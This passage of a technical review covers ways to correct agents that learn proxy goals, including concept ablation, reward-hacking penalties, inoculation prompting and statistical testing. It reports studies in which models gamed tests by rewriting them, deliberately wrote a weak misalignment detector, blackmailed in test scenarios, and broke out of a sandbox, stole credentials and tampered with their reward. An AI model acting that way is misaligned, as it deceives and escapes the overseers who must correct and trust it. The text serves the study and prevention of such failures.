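The CoinRun experiment measured cost as the percentage of time steps on which the agent asked for help. A follow-up by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, subtracts the cost from the reward. Each step under the expert's control costs

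α × (expert's average return per level / expert's average number of steps per level),

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1, an agent that always lets the expert act earns about zero overall.

For example, suppose an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so each step of help deducts 0.1α points. Without help, an agent that runs to the right earns about 5.9 points in displaced-coin levels. If help raised its score to 10, up to 82 steps of help would be worthwhile at α = 0.5, or 41 at α = 1. The deduction per step is fixed, although a person's time may be more valuable at some moments than others.

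The designer also has to choose the threshold for asking before the expert is available. Danesh and colleagues simulate this using only training levels. They train a deliberately weak agent on a small number of levels, use the normal agent as a stand-in for the expert, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair. They compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask across 19 game, maze and robot environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Methods based on action uncertainty clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments.

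These results mainly concern agents that lack skill in new conditions. The CoinRun test, for instance, changed the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin. The simulated weak agent also differs from one that confidently follows a proxy, so a threshold that suits the weak agent may be wrong for an agent that has learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A designer who suspects a particular proxy could train the weak agent to follow it, although Danesh and colleagues did not test this.

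### When asking can prevent disaster

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes while gradually asking a mentor for help less often. In each round, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

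Their first result is negative. In general, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their second result gives conditions under which the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while the share of rounds with a question falls towards zero. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known class of rules simple enough to learn, and it must transfer between similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations, the second condition is

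|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

for some fixed number L.

Whether this condition holds depends on how the agent represents situations. Suppose two situations differ only in where the coin is, and the mentor would turn back in the first and continue right in the second. In a representation that leaves out the coin, the distance between the two situations is zero. If continuing right is less safe in the first situation, no value of L satisfies the condition, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

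An agent could ask which goal is meant whenever its candidate goals recommend different actions, rather than relying on its own judgment of whether a situation is familiar. DivDis already chooses which images to label in a similar way. In CoinRun, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right end would recommend different actions as soon as the agent had to leave its path to reach the coin. None of these experiments tested this kind of trigger in an agent, and it would work only if at least one candidate had learned to recognize coins.

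## Changing what the network learns from the same training data

A designer may know which cue an agent should ignore, even with no new situations to train it on and nobody to judge its choices in them. Concept ablation removes that cue from the network's internal representation during training. Inoculation prompting addresses bad behaviour that training rewards by mistake. It adds an instruction permitting the behaviour, so that the model generalises less from it. Both methods leave the tasks and rewards unchanged.

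Nearly all the evidence comes from language models. Some experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce supplied answers, and others used reinforcement learning. The supervised results may not apply to reinforcement learning, because there a model generates its own answers and can discover a way around a correction.

### Removing a concept during training

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Networks often represent a concept as a direction, so that the hidden state lies further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which looks for such directions, has someone judge what they mean, and projects the unwanted ones out during training. If h is the hidden state and d the unwanted direction, the next layer receives

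h′ = h − (h·d / ‖d‖²) d.

Suppose a warehouse agent's hidden state has only two numbers, and the direction for "the bin is blue" is d = (0.6, 0.8). Two bins that differ only in colour then look the same after the projection:

| Bin | h | h·d | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and square | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Blue and square | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The later layers receive identical numbers, so they can't learn to treat the bins differently.

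Removing the concept after training would be less useful. Suppose a simple model adds up evidence from shape, which is +1 or −1, and colour, which is more prominent at +3 or −3. The two always have the same sign in training, and the correct output equals the shape value. Ordinary training from zero gives shape a weight of 0.1 and colour a weight of 0.3, so they contribute 0.1 and 0.9 to the output. Deleting colour at that point leaves only the 0.1 from shape. If the designer instead deletes colour before training, training gives shape a weight of 1, and the output is correct whether or not colour is present later.

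The method works even though the cue and the intended feature coincide in all the training data, because the designer supplies the missing information by choosing what to remove. Casademunt and colleagues applied it to three supervised tasks, including cases where a misleading cue was present in all the training data. They also report that misaligned answers fell roughly tenfold.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use a related method in a supervised model that reads hospital discharge notes and predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days. Such a model can pick up on templates, separators and stock phrases, which reflect how a hospital writes its notes and not how ill the patient is. To find these concepts, Mu and Chen train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions out of thousands.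 A language model reads the passages that activate each direction most strongly and decides whether it represents something clinical or an artefact. During fine-tuning, the method subtracts the artefacts:

h′ = h − Σ_j z_j W_j,

where W_j is the direction of artefact j and z_j is how strongly the autoencoder detects it.

Unlike a projection, this removes only as much of a concept as the autoencoder detects and leaves whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct unchanged. Mu and Chen chose this design to preserve clinical information, but it also preserves any part of an artefact that the autoencoder missed. When tested on notes from the same hospital database, the corrected model did better than the same network with ordinary fine-tuning. Notes from another hospital, with different templates, would be a harder test.

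### Projection in reinforcement learning

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) is the closest test of projection in reinforcement learning, but it addresses reward hacking rather than a proxy learned from a correct reward. There seems to be no published test of concept ablation fine-tuning on a game agent like the one in CoinRun.

Wu and Tang trained two small language models on programming problems and gave them access to the function that ran the tests. An attempt earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test, so a model could earn 3.5 by replacing the tests with print statements. At first, the models rewrote the tests but left in checks that their own solutions failed. They went back to trying to solve the problems, rarely succeeded, and then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with checks that always passed.

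To find a direction in the network's hidden states that corresponds to taking shortcuts, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes a plan to close support tickets without fixing anything because closures raise the score, and the second describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. They averaged the difference between the two sentences' hidden states over 60 pairs to get the direction. It correctly ordered all 20 held-out pairs and separated hacking attempts from other attempts with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

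In one set of runs, they projected this direction out while the model wrote its attempts, whenever the hidden state pointed towards it. In others, they left the hidden state alone and reduced the reward for attempts with a high shortcut score, or for attempts that Claude 4.5 Haiku judged to be hacks:

| Correction during training | Hacking rate, Phi-4-mini | Hacking rate, Llama-3.2-3B | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
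|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Projection while writing | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from the judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Penalty on the shortcut score | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang measured the share of problems that models solved without access to the tests. Models that had never had access during training solved 15.2% and 6.8%, and even the best correction did not fully restore performance to these levels.

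Projection did worst of the three, and Wu and Tang suggest the network's parameters remained "free to route around the blocked direction". They did not identify the new route, but the reward still favoured hacking, so any other internal feature that led to a hack would have been reinforced.

The best penalty changes the reward r to

r′ = r × (1 − α σ(z)) when z is above 0,

and leaves it alone otherwise. Here z is how many standard deviations an attempt's shortcut score is above the average for its group, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and α sets the strength. Wu and Tang also tried subtracting αz from the reward. The table shows what each penalty does to a successful hack with z = 1:

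| Penalty | Reward for the hack | Hacking rate after training, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, α = 1 | 0.94 | 84.0% |
| Subtract, α = 2 | 1.50 | 64.8% |
| Multiply, α = 2 | −1.62 | 24.9% |

An honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. Only the last penalty makes this hack earn less than that, which may be why that penalty worked so much better. The penalty is relative, so even when every attempt in a group is a hack, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward. This could explain why some hacking survived.

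Wu and Tang write that the shortcut score comes from the last token of the prompt, before the attempt begins. A score taken there would be the same for every attempt at a given problem, so it could not distinguish a hack from a legitimate solution. This detail needs checking before anyone copies the method.

### Concepts that the network needs, duplicates or hides

Projection removes everything along a direction, including any part of the intended goal that shares it. If the directions for the cue and the intended feature have a cosine similarity of c, the projection leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the intended feature. That is 80% when c is 0.6 and 31% when c is 0.95. Nothing is left if the network uses one direction for both, which may well happen if the two always varied together in training. A designer who can build counterfactual pairs can estimate c before training by measuring how the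 hidden state moves when only the cue changes and when only the intended feature changes.

Sometimes the agent needs the proxy concept. The agent that hoarded keys couldn't open chests without them, so removing the concept of a key would have prevented it from doing the task. The designer only wanted it to stop collecting keys at some point. Similarly, an agent in CoinRun usually has to move right to reach the coin. Ablation suits cues that the agent never needs, such as the separators in a discharge note.

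The network may also store the same information in several places. Suppose a hidden state is (c, c, s), where c is the cue and s the intended feature. Projecting out the first number gives (0, c, s), and the next layer can still read the cue from the second. This duplication occurs in real networks. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues edited also tracked the cheese outside the 11 channels they changed. A later layer may also be able to rebuild the cue from other information, such as the words of the prompt. A designer should therefore train a simple classifier to predict the cue from the hidden states after the projection, and repeat this as the agent trains. If the classifier succeeds, the agent could still learn to use the cue, but a more complex network might find the cue even if the classifier fails.

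A designer can't remove a concept that nobody has identified. Wu and Tang could write sentences about shortcuts because language models already represent that idea. Nobody could write such sentences for the maze agents that found invisible objects, because nobody knew what those agents were following.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a reinforcement learning method that doesn't require a named concept. As a language model reads a prompt, it predicts each next token. The method penalizes the KL divergence between these predictions and a reference model's, but only on the prompt, so training can still change the model's answers. In three reward-hacking tasks, the penalty kept the hacking rate below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved.

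The paper's analysis suggests that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the prompt, and the penalty discourages this. The penalty biases the model towards the reference model's interpretation of a task, so it can help only if that interpretation was sound. A game agent that starts from random weights has no such interpretation to preserve. The penalty also seems unlikely to correct a proxy that the reference model already follows.

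### Telling the model that the behaviour is allowed

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, including on unrelated tasks. This effect is called emergent misalignment. The first demonstration used supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced the effect with reinforcement learning.

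The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming tasks.

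The researchers then changed the instructions that came before each training task. Instructions that permitted or encouraged cheating reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, a figure cited in *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026). Strict warnings against cheating increased the misbehaviour. Anthropic says it now uses inoculation prompting when training its Claude models, as a backstop for hacks that nobody has detected.

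The proposed mechanism depends on how the model interprets its own behaviour. Rewarding a model for cheating after a warning reinforces rule-breaking as well as the particular trick. The same reward is less likely to make the model deceptive elsewhere if it had permission to cheat, because it was then following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a different account, in which the instruction ties the behaviour to a prompt that never appears in normal use.

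Both could be true. *Countdown-Code* (2026) supports the second account with a reinforcement learning test in which two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the extra instruction and almost never without it. But if any distinctive prompt were enough, strict warnings should also have helped. They had the opposite effect in Anthropic's experiments, so the meaning of the instruction seems to matter.

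### Two attempts to reproduce the effect

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) reproduced the benefit with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. In one inoculation prompt, they told the model that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". After training, they measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat, while models that cheated without permission scored higher.

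In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using only one run for each of six prompt variants. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour in the blackmail and framing scenarios. However, cheating didn't consistently lead to wider misbehaviour in their models, so the prompts often had little to prevent. They suggest that smaller open models may associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does. If so, permission to cheat would have less effect on them, because it works by weakening that association.

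This also limits the use of inoculation in game agents. A maze agent that can't read has no concept of permission, and nothing obviously corresponds to the instruction. Inoculation might apply most directly to the agent that searched the web whenever it saw an irrelevant tag, since its training could include an instruction to search on seeing the tag. None of these experiments tested this.

### What inoculation leaves behind

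Inoculated models have still learned the behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, with an instruction describing the model as a malicious assistant. After training, the model behaved well with no instruction or with an ordinary one, but the wider misbehaviour returned when it was told "You are evil" or told to write secure code.

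Other triggers are harder to anticipate. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that gave them a Hitler persona and used an inoculation prompt to suppress it. The persona returned after prompts similar to the inoculation prompt, after prompts that shared only a few words with it, and even after an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt tended to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour if it put the model in a hidden state closer to the one that the inoculation prompt produced. This predicted a trigger's strength better than comparing the texts did.

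Inoculation therefore narrows the conditions in which a model applies a flawed lesson. This can still help if those conditions are rare in use, but a designer can't assume that they are. The method also has drawbacks during training. In the test by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to cheat soonest when it was prompted to. Somebody also has to describe the unwanted behaviour in advance, and Jose and Stastny cite earlier work that found that complex traits needed specific prompts.

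### When a model states the right belief but learns the wrong lesson

An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training that might cause harm. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could instead teach the model the same idea beforehand. They used ordinary text training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair weak tests. They then trained the model using reinforcement learning with incorrect tests.

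Once reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than a model trained without them. Individual runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The documents had appeared to work, since the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates, and judged its own cheating more positively than the original model did.

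A second set of documents had the intended effect. About 19,000 of them described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The original model had no strong link between cheating and this kind of moral reasoning, and learning to cheat did not create one. After training on the documents, the model shifted markedly towards such reasoning when it learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but not override an old one. Pretraining had presumably already linked cheating with bad character, and more text about cheating may have strengthened that link. They tested only one model in one environment, and much more training on better documents might succeed. Still, the model's answers suggested that it had accepted the new belief, while its later training went in the opposite direction, so a designer can't confirm that a correction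 that edits beliefs has worked by asking the model what it believes.

### A proxy for the grader's approval

MacDiarmid and colleagues found misbehaviour that spread far beyond the training tasks. In a later experiment at Anthropic, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a narrower pattern. They used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus, Anthropic's line of large models, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They wanted to see what a real training run might produce if nobody worked to prevent hacking.

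In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. In its written reasoning, it expressed a strong desire for a high score. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task.

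OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for this kind of proxy, where the model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Correctly graded tasks can reward this proxy and the intended goal equally, as CoinRun's training levels did. On a hackable task, however, a reward-seeking model earns more than one pursuing the intended goal, so training favours the proxy.

It is unclear why this model's misbehaviour stayed closer to graded tasks than the earlier model's did. The environments were different, and the starting models may have been too. The narrower pattern is not necessarily safer, because an agent in use may meet many things that resemble a grader, such as automated tests or a performance target. Qi and colleagues found little sign of the problem in ordinary behavioural tests.

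For prevention, they recommend attacking training environments to find their weaknesses, monitoring what models do in training, and using inoculation prompting for any hacks these steps miss. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), a Japanese press report, says that Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026 to review them, and found that more than 10% had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. Repairing a hackable environment removes the reward for the proxy, while inoculation prompting leaves that reward in place and is meant to limit what else the model learns from it.

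## Checking a corrected agent and stating what is guaranteed

To check whether one of these corrections worked, a designer has to test the agent in situations where the proxy fails. Return on ordinary training levels can't show this, because the uncorrected agent already did well there. The designer should choose the test situations and the pass mark before seeing how the agent does.

### Fixing the claim and reserving the tests

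The first step is to write down a claim that the test could prove false. For the mouse that learned to go to the corner, the claim might be that the corrected agent reaches the cheese within 200 steps in more than 99% of mazes from a named generator, where the cheese is at least five squares from the corner.

The exact threshold matters because the usual definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't include one. Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward. Suppose a corrected mouse reaches the cheese within 200 steps in 97% of levels, but within 50 steps in only 80%. A designer who chooses the time limit after seeing these results can make the correction look like a success or a failure.

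The designer also keeps some constructed shifts out of the correction and saves them for testing. If training moved the cheese around small mazes, the reserved levels could include larger mazes, or mazes with a new object in the corner where the cheese used to be. New mazes of the same kind used in training show only whether the agent has memorized particular layouts, so a different kind of shift is a harder test. The designer also can't confirm a correction with the same choice tests used to pick it.

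### Measuring goal choice and competence separately

A success rate alone does not show what went wrong. In this invented example, two corrected agents each reach the cheese in 240 of 300 reserved levels:

| Agent | Reached the cheese first | Reached the corner first | Reached neither | Chose the cheese, when it reached either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 54 | 6 | 82% |
| B | 240 | 6 | 54 | 98% |

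Agent A still goes for the corner in many levels, so it needs more correction. Agent B rarely does, but it often gets stuck and probably needs more practice at navigating. Brown and Young recorded the same three outcomes, with a limit of 200 steps per episode.

The designer should also repeat the test in ordinary levels and in situations where the agent needs the behaviour that the correction discouraged. For example, the penalty for unnecessary web searches could have produced an agent that never searched.

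Results should cover each group of test levels as well as the average. Levels might be grouped by both maze size and the distance from the cheese to the corner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives an example from image classification. A model had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background predicted the answer in 98% of training images. The model was right on 97.5% of validation images, which had the same correlation. In a test with equal numbers of all four combinations of square and background, its accuracy was 51.1% on average and 1.8% on the worst combination.

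The average over groups and the worst group can also move in opposite directions, so checking only the average can miss a decline in the worst group. In a hair-colour task, one correction raised the average from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered the worst group from 38.2% to 35.8%.

### What ordinary levels can miss

Suppose that 1 level in 10,000 is distinguishing, and the designer validates the agent on 10,000 ordinary levels. The probability that these include at least one distinguishing level is

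1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

There is therefore a 37% chance that the test never examines the proxy. Raising the 63% to 95% would take about 30,000 levels.

The failure is hard to see in the average return even when the test includes a distinguishing level. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that scores 0 instead of 1 in every distinguishing level lowers its average return by only 0.0001. Suppose the agent also fails in 1% of ordinary levels through mistakes unrelated to the proxy. Its average over 10,000 levels then has a standard error of about 0.001, ten times the effect of the proxy. Even if the designer knew exactly what the average should be without the proxy, they would need about 4 million levels for the effect to be twice the standard error.

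It is much more efficient to generate distinguishing levels directly. If an agent fails in a share p of them, the probability that it passes 300 independent ones is

(1 − p)^300.

This is about 5% when p is 1%. A designer who sees no failures in 300 levels can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

### How far that bound reaches

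The 1% bound applies only to levels from the generator that produced the 300 levels. Suppose the mouse always fails when the cheese is in one particular dead end, and the generator puts it there in 0.5% of levels. There is a 22% chance that none of the 300 levels has the cheese there, so the agent could pass. If the cheese is always in that dead end when the agent is in use, the agent will fail every time.

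The designer can extend the bound to deployment by assuming a limit on how much the distribution changes. If no kind of level is more than five times as common in deployment as in the generator's output, the failure rate in deployment is at most five times as high, so the 1% bound becomes 5%. But if deployment includes something the generator never produces, no such multiple exists.

Bounds for separate groups need more data. If the designer splits the 300 levels into ten groups of 30 and sees no failures, the bound for any one group, taken alone, is 9.5%. To get a bound of 1% that holds for all ten groups at once with 95% confidence, the designer would need about 530 levels in each group, with no failures.

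These figures also describe one finished agent, not the method that produced it. Agents trained the same way can learn different goals, so a claim about the method needs several training runs, each counting as one observation. If ten agents with different random seeds all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of seeds that produce a failing agent is still 26%.

### How choosing settings brings the test distribution back

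Every correction has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, the layer to edit or when to stop training. If the designer chooses the settings that do best on the test distribution, that distribution has influenced the agent, even though the agent never trained on it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much this can matter. They compared ordinary training with eight methods for coping with new conditions, on seven image collections. Each collection came from several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and they hid one domain at a time for testing. For each method they tried 20 random combinations of settings, then compared three ways of choosing among them. One of the collections was Colored MNIST, which contains coloured digits like those in the *ZIN* experiments:

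| Basis for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy on each training domain when training leaves it out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimization had a large advantage only when researchers used images from the test domain to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. They also ask researchers to disclose any results tuned on the test domain and to limit access to that domain. Across all seven datasets, no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three rules for choosing settings.

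### Recent attempts to choose without group labels

The problem persists in newer work on spurious correlations. Many methods avoid group labels, which record whether each example follows the correlation, but often only during training. *ProME* (2026), for example, trains without them but uses group labels in the validation set to choose the final model. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, notes that methods relying on signals from early training usually need these labels to decide when to intervene, "reintroducing the supervision the methods were designed to avoid".

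Kumar's alternative blurs every training image and flags those for which a fully trained model changes its answer, on the theory that the model has memorized the exceptions and so classifies them less robustly. On Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, this flagged about 70% of the exceptions and between 3.5% and 7.3% of the other images. Retraining with more weight on the exceptions raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the weights were set using the true group labels. This is promising, but it comes from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. The method also needs some exceptions in the training data.

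Choosing settings by average validation accuracy can work well enough when the validation data resemble the test data. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), the method chosen this way, with no group labels used at any stage, reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 90.9% with the labels. The paper attributes this strong result to a validation set that was representative of the test distribution, and a designer without test data doesn't have such a set.

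Delzer and Bender studied the harder case, where the validation images contain the same strong correlation as the training images. In most of their experiments, each minority group had only two validation images. A model that is right half the time on such a group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. If a designer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly get both right by chance.

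One of their corrections projects an unwanted direction out of the network, much like concept ablation, which requires choosing a layer. In a version of the hair-colour task, the first layer did best in validation, but the sixth did best in the test. In another task, where they had to find the groups by inspecting the model's explanations, choosing one correction's settings by validation was about as arbitrary as choosing them at random.

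The method that most often performed best needed no group labels. It generated altered images, had a judge classify them, and used the judge's feedback to decide when to stop. The judge was a model trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert, so it supplied the information that the biased images lacked.

*ShakyPrepend* (2026) finds that choosing settings by the worst group's loss is unreliable when there are few validation examples, and that the overall loss is often a better guide. But a rare proxy failure barely affects the overall loss, so a designer who can generate levels should instead build more of those that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

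The designer also has to know which groups matter. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) distinguishes between knowing none, some or all of the relevant groups when choosing settings, and treats full knowledge as stronger supervision. A report on a corrected agent should state whether the designer knew none, some or all of them.

### Keeping confirmation separate from development

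A rule for choosing settings can overfit the test data. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) guarded against this by developing a rule on two image collections and confirming it on two others. The rule first narrowed 64 combinations of settings to the 16 that did best on ordinary validation data. It then selected the combination with the highest average accuracy minus standard deviation across domains when training left out each domain in turn. Zaveri fixed the rule before training or testing any model on the second pair of collections.

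The rule hardly helped there. It raised accuracy by 0.097 percentage points compared with ordinary validation (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), and it did worse in nine of the 14 test domains. Individual results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. A higher score on the training domains was not evidence of success, because the rule selected for that score.

An agent's designer can follow the same order, using one set of constructed shifts to choose settings and leaving a second set unused until the agent is final. If the agent fails on the second set and the designer then changes the agent, that set has become development data, and the changed agent needs new tests.

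Repeated attempts can make even a demanding test unreliable. Suppose a designer makes 20 corrected agents, each of which fails in 1% of distinguishing levels, and tests each on its own sample of 300. The chance that at least one has no failures is 63%. If the designer reports only that agent, the 95% bound no longer holds with 95% confidence. The report should therefore include the number of agents tested, or the designer should test the chosen agent again on fresh levels.

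### Four claims that need different evidence

A theorem about an ideal optimizer, such as the regret theorem, describes the policy that training would produce if it came close enough to its objective. To apply the regret theorem to a trained network, the designer would have to show that the network's regret is low in the worst level the adversary could have chosen. Average regret over sampled levels can't show this.

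A statistical bound on a finished agent's performance on a named distribution doesn't depend on how the designer produced the agent. It requires independent levels from that distribution, a correct way to score the agent on them, and a test that did not influence the choice of agent.

An empirical improvement on chosen shifts means that the corrected agent did better than a comparable uncorrected one in situations built for the test. This shows that the method can work, but not that it will work under other shifts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same distinction to edits inside language models. If an edit makes a model refuse more requests, researchers can claim that it has this effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism behind refusal or that the effect will extend to new ways of getting around refusals.

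An agent robust to any shift would pursue the intended goal whatever changes. Training experience alone cannot provide this robustness, because if two designers intend different goals that agree in training, the agent can have a regret of at least 1/2 for one of them. Additional information can rule out particular proxies, but it must still be combined with an assumption about how the conditions of use may differ from those in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable when the test domain is unavailable.

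No method in the table below supports robustness to any shift. All of them can produce an agent that the designer then tests for a statistical bound. They differ in their theorems, in their experimental evidence and in what they assume:

| Method | Theorem about an ideal version | Improvement on chosen shifts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding distinguishing levels | None | CoinRun and mazes | The levels break the right correlation, and their reward is correct |
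| Minimax-regret training | Near-best return on any distribution over the available levels | Maze games, with some failures | The adversary finds the revealing levels, and their reward is correct |
| Comparing known groups | Recovery of the stable features under stated conditions | Image and satellite classifiers | Every misleading cue changes between groups |
| Altering data with a causal model | Identification of the causal graph under stated conditions | Simulated driving and robot tasks | The model is right about what affects the reward |
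| Feedback from a judge | None | A maze agent and a language-model agent | The agent can't profit from the judge's mistakes |
| Choosing among several candidate goals | No guarantee from disagreement alone | Classifiers, and one CoinRun test | One candidate is the intended goal, and the chooser recognises it |
| Asking for help | Nearly the mentor's safety, with ever fewer questions | CoinRun, where random asking did as well or better | The agent's representation captures the differences that matter |
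| Concept ablation | None | Language models | The agent doesn't need the concept and can't recover it elsewhere |
| Inoculation prompting | None | Language models, with mixed results | Conditions of use don't bring back the suppressed behaviour |

Adding distinguishing levels is often the simplest correction when the designer knows what to vary, even though it has no theorem in this table. Having a theorem therefore does not make a method the best choice. The designer can also use the assumptions to decide what to test. For example, after concept ablation, the reserved shifts should include cases where the agent could recover the deleted cue from other information.

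### An acceptable statement and an overclaim

Suppose a team has corrected the maze agent with regret training and tested it in 300 reserved mazes. An assessor could accept this statement of the invented results:

The team trained one agent and fixed its settings before the final test. It defined failure as not reaching the cheese within 200 steps. The test used 300 independent mazes from a named generator. Each maze was larger than any in training and had the cheese at least five squares from the corner. The agent failed in none of them, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on its failure rate for this generator. The uncorrected agent failed in 171 of the same mazes, going to the corner in 160 of them. The test had four groups of 75 mazes, so the bound for any one group, taken alone, is 3.9%. In ordinary mazes, both agents reached the cheese 99% of the time. The team did not test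 other kinds of shift, and one training run does not show how reliably the method works.

With the same results, this statement would claim too much:

> Regret training removed the corner proxy. The agent now pursues the intended goal and is guaranteed to generalize safely to new environments.

The test measured only the agent's behavior, so the proxy may still be present in its network. Lee and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while using very different internal mechanisms. The 300 successful runs don't guarantee success in new environments, which include mazes the generator can't produce. A guarantee would require proof that this network came close to the minimax-regret optimum.
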